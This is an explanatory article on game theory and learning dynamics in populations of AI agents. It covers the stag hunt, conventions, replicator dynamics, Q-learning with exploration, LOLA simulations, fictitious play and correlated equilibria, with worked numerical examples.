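# How equilibria emerge in populations of interacting AI agents

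## What does it mean for an equilibrium to emerge without a designer?

When many AI agents interact, their behaviour can settle into a stable pattern that nobody designed. For example, agents that must refer to the same object may end up sharing one name for it, and pricing programs used by rival shops may end up keeping prices high. An agent here is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes. In research on the subject, it is usually either a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward, or a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in a population that persists because the agents' own rules or incentives don't lead them to depart from it.

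The concepts for studying such patterns are much older than AI agents. Most come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some come from a philosophical debate about convention that David Hume began in the eighteenth century.

### Two games

A game consists of players, the actions available to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how well the player does. For a reinforcement learner, it is the reward signal; for a language-model agent, it is usually a score described in the prompt. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. In a single-round game, it may be one action, such as "hunt stag", or a probability for each action.

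Rousseau told a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if each stays at his post, while a hare runs past one of them. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) turns this story into a game in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0, and one who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

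| | Hunt stag | Hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) calls the equilibrium strict if any such change makes the player worse off. The stag hunt has two strict equilibria. If both players hunt stag, a player that switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a player that switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3.

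Both players do better in the stag equilibrium, but they may not reach it, because each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If a player thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, stag yields 4p on average and hare yields 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. Skyrms points out that a player who has no idea what to expect, and so treats the two actions as equally likely, should hunt hare. Stag would yield only 2 on average. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* uses the game-theory terms for these properties, calling stag payoff dominant and hare risk dominant.

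The prisoner's dilemma looks similar and works differently. Police question two suspects separately, and each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by confessing. With one common choice of payoffs, the table looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore the better choice in a single round whatever the partner does, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Trust would solve the stag hunt, because a player who is sure the other will hunt stag wants to hunt stag too. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust makes things worse, if anything, because a player gains 2 by defecting against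 a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector.

Both games have an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than they could be. An equilibrium is a pattern that sustains itself, whether or not it is good for the players.

### From two players to a population

With many agents, we track the population state, which is the share of agents using each strategy at a given moment. Suppose agents in a large population are paired at random for each stag hunt, and let x be the share that hunts stag. A stag hunter meets another stag hunter with probability x, so hunting stag yields 4x on average, while hunting hare still yields 3. The two yields are equal when x = 3/4.

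If agents move, by whatever mechanism, towards the strategy that has had the higher payoff, the starting mix can determine where they end up, even with the same agents and payoffs. The standard model of this process is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If 80 per cent hunt stag, the payoff from hunting stag is 3.2, compared with 3 for the alternative, and its share grows until everyone hunts stag. If 70 per cent hunt stag, the payoff is 2.8, and its share shrinks to zero.

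The two end states are stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a stable state as one that a population never leaves once it enters, and stays near once it comes close enough. A mix of exactly three quarters stag hunters is also an equilibrium, since neither strategy has a higher payoff, but it is unstable. If a few agents change their choice, the population moves towards all-hare or all-stag. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a population ends at that equilibrium. The basin of all-hare is the range below 75 per cent stag hunters and the basin of all-stag is the range above, so the worse outcome has a basin three times as wide. That does not make it three times as likely, since real populations need not start at a random point in the range.

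When a population that starts at 70 per cent stag hunters slides into hare hunting, its average payoff per agent falls from 2.86 to about 2.44 before rising to 3. Each switch to hare helps the agent that makes it but hurts the remaining stag hunters, who now meet fewer partners. The average falls even though every agent follows only the rule "do what pays me more". Skyrms asked how a population of hare hunters could reach the stag equilibrium under dynamics of this kind, and concluded that it can't. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare pays best, so any small group of stag hunters dwindles.

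### What the designer decides

"Without central design" means that no agent or rule specifies the outcome. In every experiment with AI agents, someone still wrote the payoffs, the prompt or learning rule, and the procedure that decides which agents interact, and those choices determine which equilibria exist.

Games differ in how much their payoffs leave open. The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the starting mix of strategies or chance selects between them. The one-round prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, so whoever wrote the payoff table has in effect settled where payoff-seeking agents will end up, even if no instruction mentions defection. Agents reach the outcome through their own choices in both games, but only the stag hunt could have ended differently under the same rules, which makes a claim of emergence much more interesting there. An experimenter can run the same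 set-up again from different starting points to check whether the outcome changes. The answer may fall between yes and no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers of convention now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely each solution was to arise.

The existence of an explicit rule does not prove that people behave as they do because of it. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, asks why British drivers keep to the left. The law requires it, but British drivers break plenty of other traffic laws, and even those who drive drunk, at the risk of heavy penalties, usually keep left. The better explanation is that drivers want to avoid hitting oncoming cars. Two cars that approach each other pass safely if both move left or both move right. Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, a summary of Sugden's paper, lists both patterns as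 Nash equilibria, along with a third in which each driver picks a side at random. Once nearly everyone keeps left, each driver has a reason to keep left even without enforcement.

Sugden's other example was a rule that had no legal backing. In a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast, whoever came first to a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the driftwood there and pile it above the tide line. Two stones on top marked the pile as his, but he lost his claim if he had not carried the wood away after two more high tides. Sugden wanted to explain how such rules can evolve "without conscious human design" and last without formal enforcement.

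### Conventions that nobody agreed on

Sugden was building on a line of thought that starts with Hume, who observed that two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke though neither has promised the other anything. The modern version comes from Lewis's *Convention* (1969), whose account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis treated a convention as a solution to a coordination problem, a recurring situation in which the members of a group want to match their actions and have more than one way to do it.

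In Lewis's definition, a convention is a regularity that everyone conforms to and expects everyone else to conform to. Their preferences must roughly agree, and each must prefer that everybody conform, provided that nearly everybody does. There must also be an alternative regularity that would have served in the same way, which makes the convention arbitrary. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

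By this standard a convention is a special kind of Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, and so has no reason to want them to hunt hare. Universal hare hunting is therefore a stable equilibrium but not a convention under Lewis's definition. The philosopher Seumas Miller objected that stag hunting would then have no conventional alternative, so Lewis would have to deny that it is a convention either, which Miller found implausible. Critics also question Lewis's requirement of common knowledge, and it would be strange to require it of a simple learning program that stores only its own past rewards. For populations of such programs, it is safer to use the broader term "equilibrium" and keep "convention" for arbitrary behaviour that each agent follows because the others do.

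One of Lewis's favourite cases shows how a convention keeps itself going. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system once cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call did not resume. By custom, the original caller rang back. Residents expected this because it had worked before, and by acting on that expectation they confirmed it for everyone else.

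That explains why the custom lasts and leaves open how it began. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, makes this point and fills the gap with a small model. (Salience is the quality of standing out from the alternatives.)

Players in a large population meet in random pairs and cannot recognise one another, so nobody can build a reputation. When a phone call is interrupted, each player either rings back or waits. Both get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. At first nobody pays attention to who made the original call. Waiting scores higher on average when more than half the players tend to ring back, and ringing back scores higher when fewer than half do. The population therefore settles at 50 per cent ringing back, and half of all interrupted calls fail to resume.

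Then players begin to notice who was the caller and who was the receiver. Suppose that callers, by chance, have recently rung back 55 per cent of the time. A receiver now does slightly better by waiting. As more receivers wait, callers do better by ringing back, until every caller rings back and every receiver waits. The expectation that callers would ring back had no basis at first, but it came true because people acted on it. If callers had happened to ring back less than half the time, the opposite custom would have formed.

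Sugden acknowledges a difficulty in his own argument, which is that real situations contain countless possible regularities (callers might ring back only on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays), and a chance pattern may vanish before anyone notices it. He concludes that conventions grow from patterns that already stand out to most people in the same way. Skyrms gives chance a larger role. The disagreement matters for AI agents because only some kinds start with a shared sense of what stands out.

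### Scale, repetition and reinforcement

Three conditions could plausibly make such patterns form: the number of agents (scale), repeated interaction (repetition), and the strengthening of behaviour that has been rewarded (reinforcement). None is part of the definition of an equilibrium. For example, two careful strangers who meet once and both hunt hare are already in equilibrium. The conditions are relevant to how a population reaches an equilibrium and which one it reaches, so their contribution needs to be tested.

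How much the size of a population matters can depend on the game. In the stag hunt between random pairs, the threshold is 75 per cent for any large population. If the hunt fails unless everyone joins, cooperation becomes much harder as the group grows. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. With the payoffs above, and hunters who decide independently, a member of a party of ten should hunt stag only if each of the others is more than about 96.9 per cent likely to do so. In a party of a thousand, the figure is about 99.97 per cent.

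Repetition covers two situations that are easy to confuse. In one, the same two agents meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other. Skyrms shows that a high enough chance of another round can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the other, members of a population keep facing the same problem with strangers, as in Sugden's telephone model, so they can't retaliate against a particular partner.

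Reinforcement is any process that makes an action more likely after it has succeeded. It may change an agent's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), fill its memory with past successes, or lead agents to copy successful neighbours. It has no bias towards good outcomes. The same process leads a population where 80 per cent hunt stag to all hunt stag, and one where 70 per cent do to all hunt hare. Reinforcement is also hard to separate from repetition, since every extra round is another chance to learn. An experiment can separate them by, for instance, letting agents keep playing while wiping their memories between rounds.

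Researchers study these conditions in two main kinds of AI population. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how they differ. Conventional reinforcement learners start with no prior knowledge and learn their behaviour from rewards, in simple matrix games or simulated markets. Language-model agents start with extensive knowledge from their training text, including assumptions about social behaviour, and can adapt during a game by reading the record of earlier rounds while their weights stay fixed. There is less evidence from open settings, where agents interact outside a fixed payoff table.

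In a position paper, Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that studying agents individually cannot fully explain what a group of them does. The stag hunt supports a modest version of this claim, since identical agents reach opposite outcomes depending on the population's starting mix of strategies. But copies of one language model may all favour the same option before they interact, in which case their agreement would owe more to training than to interaction. To distinguish the two effects, an experimenter has to know what the agents choose when they are alone.

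## How does reinforcement move a population towards an equilibrium?

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a population's final state depends on which side of the 75 per cent threshold it starts on, if agents drift towards the action that has brought them higher payoffs. This drift can come from changes to an agent's weights, a memory of past payoffs or the copying of successful agents, but the mathematics covers some of these forms of reinforcement much better than others.

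### Three forms of reinforcement

The simplest learners keep a probability for each action, or a table estimating each action's payoff, and update these numbers after every round. A neural network learns in a similar way by changing its weights. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish in tasks outside the training, such as the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. A payoff in one game can alter a network's behaviour in another because many behaviours depend on the same weights, whereas a reward in a value table changes only the entry for the rewarded action.

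For a language model with fixed weights, the memory is a record in the prompt of its choices, its partner's choices and the scores it received. A table-based learner follows an explicit update rule, but a language model's response to this record depends on its training. It might repeat choices that scored well, choose based on a prediction of its partner's next move, or ignore the scores, so experimenters have to measure each model's tendency separately. Once a round drops out of the prompt, it no longer directly influences the model's choices, whereas a changed weight keeps its new value until further training.

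Copying does not require any individual agent to learn. An agent may adopt the action of another that is doing better, or a developer may delete the worst performers and duplicate the best. *Basins of Attraction* notes that imitators need to know only the payoffs of the actions they encounter and need no beliefs about what others will do. It adds that imitation by individuals amounts to reinforcement learning by the population.

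Real populations may combine these forms. Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) study how quickly agents learn from reward to rely on social information, so copying may itself be learned through reinforcement. In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, Golman (2010) compared populations that imitate the best performer, populations that follow the replicator dynamics, and mixtures of the two. In certain games, the mixture almost always reached an equilibrium that either kind of population would very rarely reach alone.

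### From one learner to an equation for many

Cross's rule is about as simple as a learning rule can be, and it makes the link between individual learning and population change easy to see. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states it for payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The learner stores one probability per action. After it plays an action and receives a payoff u, it raises that action's probability p to

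p + αu(1 − p)

and multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − αu. The step size α is a small positive number. A payoff of 1 therefore moves the learner a fraction α of the way towards always playing that action, and a payoff of 0 leaves it where it was.

Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 4 fits them into this range, with 1 for hunting stag together, 0.75 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Suppose a learner and its partner each hunt stag with probability 0.8, and α is 0.1.

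| What happens | Chance | Learner's payoff | Change in its probability of hunting stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 0.64 | 1 | +0.02 |
| Learner hunts stag alone | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner hunts hare | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

The average change is 0.64 × 0.02 − 0.20 × 0.06 = +0.0008. The learner never compares stag with hare. Every hare it catches makes it more likely to hunt hare again, and the average change slightly favours stag only because the learner hunts and catches stag much more often than hare.

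The same sum works for any game. Let p be the probability of one action and u its average payoff against the current partners. With probability p the learner plays this action, and p then rises by αu(1 − p) on average. If it plays another action instead, with probability q and average payoff v, then p falls by αvp. The expected change is therefore

αpu(1 − p) − αp × (the sum of qv over the other actions).

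Multiplying out the first term gives αpu − αp × pu. The product pu is exactly what the sum over the other actions lacks to become a sum over all actions, and that full sum is the learner's average payoff, ū. So

expected change in p = αp(u − ū).

This is the replicator dynamics multiplied by a factor α, which sets the speed. The probability that one learner chooses an action replaces the share of a population that uses a strategy. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this type, taken from 1950s psychology, converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. Biologists had used the equation to describe animals that breed and die, and Börgers and Sarin presented their result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory.

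A single round can move a learner much further than the expected change. In the example above, the average gain is 0.0008, but one hare round takes the learner from 0.80 to 0.74. Its partner, now facing a stag hunter less than 75 per cent of the time, does better by hunting hare. Smaller steps reduce this problem, because the expected changes add up in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of chance grows only with roughly the square root of that number. With α at 0.001, a hare round lowers the learner's probability of hunting stag by just 0.0006. Even then, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the theorem covers a fixed, finite stretch of time, so it does not establish where a learner with a given step size will be after an unlimited number of rounds.

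The limit holds only under certain conditions. In the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin show that when these fail, a second effect, probability matching, joins the replicator process. Psychologists use this term for choosing actions in proportion to how often they succeed, instead of always choosing the best one. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several reinforcement schemes other than Cross's rule that also lead to the replicator equation.

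Copying also leads to the replicator dynamics. Suppose each agent plays a single action and occasionally looks at another agent picked at random. If the other's action has the higher average payoff, the observer switches to it with a probability proportional to the gap. In a stag hunt with a share x of stag hunters, meetings between a stag hunter and a hare hunter occur in proportion to x(1 − x), so x changes in proportion to x(1 − x) times the payoff gap, as in the replicator dynamics. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) uses this equivalence to move between a large population and a single learner, since the same equations govern the population's make-up and the learner's mixed strategy.

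In both processes, the factor p at the front of the equation keeps an action with probability zero at zero, however high its payoff would be. A Cross learner never tries such an action, and an imitator has nobody to copy it from. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) therefore requires every strategy to be present initially for its analysis of where the replicator dynamics lead.

### The stag hunt in motion

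With the original payoffs, stag hunters earn 4x on average and the whole population earns 4x² + 3(1 − x). The difference is (1 − x)(4x − 3), so the share of stag hunters changes at the rate

x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

The sign of 4x − 3 determines whether the share of stag hunters rises or falls, and x(1 − x) determines much of the speed. If the share starts at 0.8, it grows at a rate of 0.032. The rate rises to 0.054 at 0.9, then drops to about 0.01 by 0.99 because few hare hunters remain to convert, and the share approaches 1. If the share starts at 0.7, the rate is −0.042. It reaches −0.25 when half the population hunts stag, and the share goes to 0.

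For Cross learners with a step size of 0.01, solving the equation gives about 2,000 rounds per agent for the climb from 0.8 to 0.99 and about 1,500 for the fall from 0.7 to 0.01.

This calculation treats all the learners as identical. If they differ, each one's probability p changes on average by αp(1 − p)(x − 3/4) per round, where x is now the population's average. Averaging over the agents gives

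α(x − 3/4)[x(1 − x) − V],

where V is the variance of p across the population. The dividing line stays at 75 per cent, but disagreement slows everything down. In the extreme case, where every agent has become certain of one action, V equals x(1 − x) and all movement stops. A population with 90 per cent committed stag hunters and 10 per cent committed hare hunters would then stay that way under Cross's rule, although each hare hunter could earn 3.6 instead of 3 by switching. If the agents copied one another, the same population would move to all-stag. So a pattern can persist because of the agents' learning rule even when their incentives point elsewhere, and the average alone can't reveal whether that has happened. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, deal with this by following the whole distribution of learners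 with a single partial differential equation, which they checked against simulations of a variety of learning methods and games.

### What exploration adds

Q-learning, also a standard rule in simulations of pricing, avoids the problem of untried actions. In a game with no changing environment, the learner keeps an estimate Q of the reward from each action. After receiving a reward r for an action, it changes that action's estimate to Q + α(r − Q). If it always chose the action with the highest estimate, it might never discover that another had become better. Many Q-learners therefore use softmax choice, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T controls exploration. When T is close to zero, the learner nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, and when T is very high, it chooses almost at random.

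For two actions, the softmax formula implies that the gap between the estimates for stag and hare equals T ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the probability of hunting stag. Learning pulls the estimated gap towards the actual payoff gap, which is 4x − 3 when all agents behave alike. So x rises when 4x − 3 is larger than T ln(x/(1 − x)) and falls when it is smaller. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive the general equation. With these payoffs and a suitable unit of time, it becomes

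rate of change of x = x(1 − x)[4x − 3 − T ln(x/(1 − x))].

Without the logarithm, this is the replicator equation. The logarithm is the exploration term. It pushes the population towards an even split, lowering x when stag hunters are in the majority and raising x when they are in the minority. As either action becomes rare, this term grows without limit relative to the payoff gap, so neither action can die out. The derivation assumes that the learner updates its estimates for both actions at the same pace. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken, and Garrido-Merchán notes that the equation is then an approximation.

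Exploration moves the resting points to where 4x − 3 equals T ln(x/(1 − x)). At T = 0.2 there are still three. The stag point falls from 100 per cent stag hunters to about 99.2, and the hare point is practically at zero. The dividing line between them moves much further, from 75 per cent to about 83. A population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters would have ended with everyone hunting stag without exploration, but now moves to the hare point.

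When T reaches about 0.28, the stag point and the dividing line meet at roughly 92.5 per cent and disappear. Above that temperature, every starting mix leads to hare. At T = 0.3, a softmax learner that knows the true payoffs hunts hare 3.4 per cent of the time even if everyone else always hunts stag. If all the agents do this, stag becomes slightly less rewarding, so they hunt hare 5.3 per cent of the time, then 6.8 per cent, and so on until hardly anyone hunts stag.

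Game theorists call such resting points quantal response equilibria. Each agent's choices are a softmax response to the payoffs that result from the others' actual behaviour, including their mistakes. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that a smooth version of Q-learning converges to these equilibria in weighted potential games, which include the stag hunt. In these games, when an agent switches actions, the change in its payoff equals the change in a single shared function, multiplied by a scaling factor for that agent.

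In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, exploration only shifts the single resting point. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, learners settle at about 23 per cent cooperation. They cooperate that often because their choices are noisy. An experimenter who saw only the cooperation rate could easily mistake it for a preference for cooperation.

A temporary increase in exploration can permanently change which equilibrium agents reach. Leonardos and Piliouras let two Q-learners settle near the stag equilibrium of a slightly different stag hunt, then raised exploration and brought it back down to zero. The agents did not return to stag, because while exploration was high, the only resting point was on the hare side. By the time the stag equilibrium reappeared, the agents were already in the hare equilibrium's basin of attraction. Enough exploration by just one agent has the same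 effect.

Whether this does harm depends on the payoffs. The resting point that survives is normally the one near the risk-dominant equilibrium. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, that equilibrium is hare. In Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt, a joint stag hunt yields 6 and two hare hunters get only 2 each, so stag is risk-dominant and survives. Leonardos and Piliouras also simulated a game with ten actions per player and random payoffs, starting from 100 different points. The learners first settled at various local optima. After a cycle of exploration, they all ended at the best one. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends this analysis to games in which actions also change the environment, and finds that exploration helps there.

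### Two hundred thousand learners

The replicator equation needs only one number per strategy. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, instead simulated 200,000 agents, each learning its own policy. An earlier version, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the method in detail. Each agent has one preference number per action, and a softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. At each step, the program shuffles the population and pairs the agents at random, and each agent takes one learning step against its partner. Because the games are small, the researchers could write the learning step as a short matrix formula, so a consumer graphics card can run thousands of steps in seconds. The formula uses the partner's probabilities rather than a sampled action, which removes some of the randomness that affects a Cross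 learner.

The simulations compare two learning rules. Policy gradient, which the researchers call naive learning, changes an agent's preferences in the direction that most increases its expected payoff against the current partner. Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, also takes into account that the partner is learning. It predicts the partner's next naive step and looks for the change that will pay best once that step has happened. (A newer learning-aware algorithm by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues does without the second derivatives that LOLA uses.)

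Under policy gradient, the preference for an action changes by p(u − ū). The replicator dynamics apply the same expression to the action's probability. Converting preferences into probabilities adds another factor, so with two actions the speed of learning is proportional to the square of p(1 − p). For the same payoff gap, an agent that chooses one action 99 per cent of the time changes more slowly than an agent that chooses each action half the time, by a factor of about 25 under the replicator dynamics and about 640 under policy gradient.

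In the simulated stag hunt, hunting hare gives a payoff of 1, hunting stag alone gives 0 and hunting stag together gives s. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only when the other agent's chance of doing so is above 1/s. The agents started with policies scattered around a 50 per cent chance of hunting stag, which is below that threshold whenever s is less than 2. Naive learners all ended up hunting hare, as the replicator dynamics predict, while LOLA learners all ended up hunting stag from the same start.

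When Bouteiller and colleagues mixed LOLA and naive learners with s at 1.8, the whole population moved to stag only if LOLA agents made up more than 86 per cent of it. The required share falls as s rises and reaches zero at s = 2, where the dividing line passes the starting point. The high threshold makes sense because a LOLA learner values the chance to draw its partner towards stag, and in a fixed pair it would benefit from doing so. In a population of 200,000 it will almost never meet that partner again, so it benefits only if most of the other agents also draw their partners towards stag.

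The hawk-dove game departs from the standard picture in a different way. Two agents compete for food worth 2. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight and both get a negative payoff. If that payoff is −2, hawks and doves earn the same when a third of the population plays hawk, and the replicator dynamics lead there. A single naive learner that trains against itself learns to play hawk with that probability. In a population, however, Bouteiller and colleagues found that agents gradually split into near-certain hawks and near-certain doves, though the split was still incomplete after 10,000 steps. The population's average matched the equilibrium, as the replicator dynamics predict, but hardly any agent played hawk a third of the time.

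This is probably because neither action has an advantage once the average reaches the equilibrium, so learning no longer pushes individuals consistently towards either one. Chance encounters still push them back and forth, and those who come close to always choosing one action get stuck there. LOLA learners split in the same way, but a single LOLA learner training against itself settles on playing hawk 70 per cent of the time, which is not an equilibrium.

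Bouteiller and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the agreement between averages and Nash equilibria, because it results from pairing agents at random. If the same two agents always met, each pair would settle into one hawk and one dove, so half the population would be hawks however harmful fights were.

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. LOLA learners all adopted this mixture, even when 70 per cent of the population were naive learners. A population of naive learners instead split into three groups, each specialising in one action. After about 4,000 steps, one group had by chance become slightly larger than the others. A few agents kept moving towards the action that beats the largest group, which eventually created a new majority for others to beat, so the population kept cycling.

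## Does learning always end in an equilibrium?

Simple learning rules reach a Nash equilibrium in some classes of game, but in others they can cycle or wander forever, as the naive learners did in rock-paper-scissors. In every game with finitely many players and actions, certain learners can still achieve a weaker guarantee, that in the long run they would have gained almost nothing by following some simple alternative. Their average play then has a stable property even if play never settles.

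### Games in which learning converges

Potential games, such as the stag hunt, are the easiest case because a single function, the potential, tracks every agent's gains and losses from switching actions. Suppose two agents earn 4 each if both hunt stag, while an agent hunting hare always earns 3 and one hunting stag alone earns 0. The potential can then be 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ. For example, an agent that switches from hare to stag to join a stag hunter gains 1, and the potential also rises by 1. If agents switch one at a time, and only when they gain, every switch raises the potential. Because there are finitely many combinations of actions, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by switching alone. That equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. In this game, the potential is highest when both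 hunt hare, even though both would earn more if they both hunted stag.

The argument fails if agents move at the same time. Suppose one hunts stag, the other hunts hare, and each then picks the best reply to the other's last action. They swap actions every round and never coordinate. Fictitious play avoids this cycle by using all past rounds. Each player assumes that its opponent draws actions from a fixed mix, estimates that mix from that history, and plays the best reply to it. After two rounds of this mismatch, each has seen the other hunt stag half the time, which is below the 75 per cent threshold, so both hunt hare from then on.

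Fictitious play converges in potential games and also in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) traces the zero-sum result to work by Brown and Robinson in 1951. The argument uses the total that each player's best single action would have earned against the opponent's record of past play. If the two players' totals add up to zero, their records form an equilibrium. In each round, both players choose the action with the highest total, so each total normally grows by what that player earns. Because the two players' earnings cancel out, the sum of the totals grows only when a player's best action changes. This sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the possible improvement per round shrinks to zero.

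### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

This result concerns the record of play, which can converge even when the play itself does not. Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Both open with rock, and both keep their current action when another looks equally good. They then play paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times, and every later run is three rounds longer than the one before.

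By the end of the hundredth run, the agents have played 14,851 rounds, and the last 297 were all rock. Over all the rounds, though, they have played 34.0 per cent rock, 32.7 per cent paper and 33.3 per cent scissors. The runs get longer, but the total number of rounds grows faster, so the shares approach the equilibrium of a third each.

The replicator dynamics also circle in this game. Let r, p and s be the shares of a population that play rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p on average, while the population as a whole earns zero. The share r therefore grows at a relative rate of s − p, p at r − s, and s at p − r. These rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. At equilibrium the product is 1/27. A population that starts with half its members playing rock and a quarter playing each of the others has a product of 1/32, so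 it can never reach the equilibrium and follows a closed loop around it. Over one loop, r returns to its starting value, so s − p averages zero. The same holds for the other pairs, so each share averages a third.

### Regret and correlated equilibrium

An agent's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing that action, if the others had acted as they did. The two agents using fictitious play tied every round and earned nothing. Always playing paper would have earned either of them 100 points over the 14,851 rounds, so their regret for paper was only 0.007 per round, and it tends to zero as play continues.

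A stricter measure of regret is how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it chose that action. Whenever a player chose rock, its opponent also chose rock. If the player had chosen paper each time instead, it would have won all 5,050 of those rounds. Averaged over all rounds, this regret is 0.34 per round, and it does not shrink as play continues.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) bases a learning rule called regret matching on this second kind. After playing action j, a player calculates, for every other action k, what its total payoff would be if it had played k each time it played j. It may switch to k only if this total is higher than its actual one, with probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise it repeats j. The player needs to know its own payoffs and the record of play,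 but not the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts the rule to players who, like simple reinforcement learners, know only their available actions and the payoffs they have received.

If everyone uses regret matching, these regrets vanish and the frequencies of the different combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. Robert Aumann introduced this concept in 1974. Imagine a referee who draws a combination of actions at random, from probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player its own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what its instruction implies about the others. In symbols, for each player and each pair of actions j and k,

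Σ ψ(s) × [payoff from k − payoff from j] ≤ 0,

where ψ(s) is the probability of a combination s, and the sum runs over all combinations in which the player is told to play j. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' instructions are independent of one another.

In the earlier hawk-dove game, two doves get 1 each, two hawks get −2 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. The referee picks dove–dove, hawk–dove or dove–hawk with equal probability. A player told to be a hawk knows that the other has been told to be a dove, and gets 2 by obeying instead of 1. A player told to be a dove faces a hawk half the time, so it averages 0.5 by obeying and 0 by playing hawk. Since each does better by obeying when the other obeys, both obey and they never fight. If each player instead chose hawk independently a third of the time, they would fight in one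 round out of nine. Learners have no referee, but Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the shared history of play can coordinate them.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide whether to follow the referee before hearing its instruction, and a player that declines must play one fixed action throughout. If learners' regret for every fixed action vanishes, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which is larger than the set of correlated equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result. The players using fictitious play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium in which they play rock–rock, paper–paper and scissors–scissors a third of the time each. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock would do better with paper.

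Coarse correlated equilibria can include obviously wasteful behaviour. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two radio channels and 0 otherwise, and each can also throw away 0.1. If they alternate between the channels in step and always throw away the 0.1, each earns 0.9 per round. An agent that stayed on one channel and kept the 0.1 would have matched the same partner only half the time, earning 0.5 on average. No fixed action would have done better than alternating, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both agents could have earned 1 in every round by alternating and keeping the 0.1.

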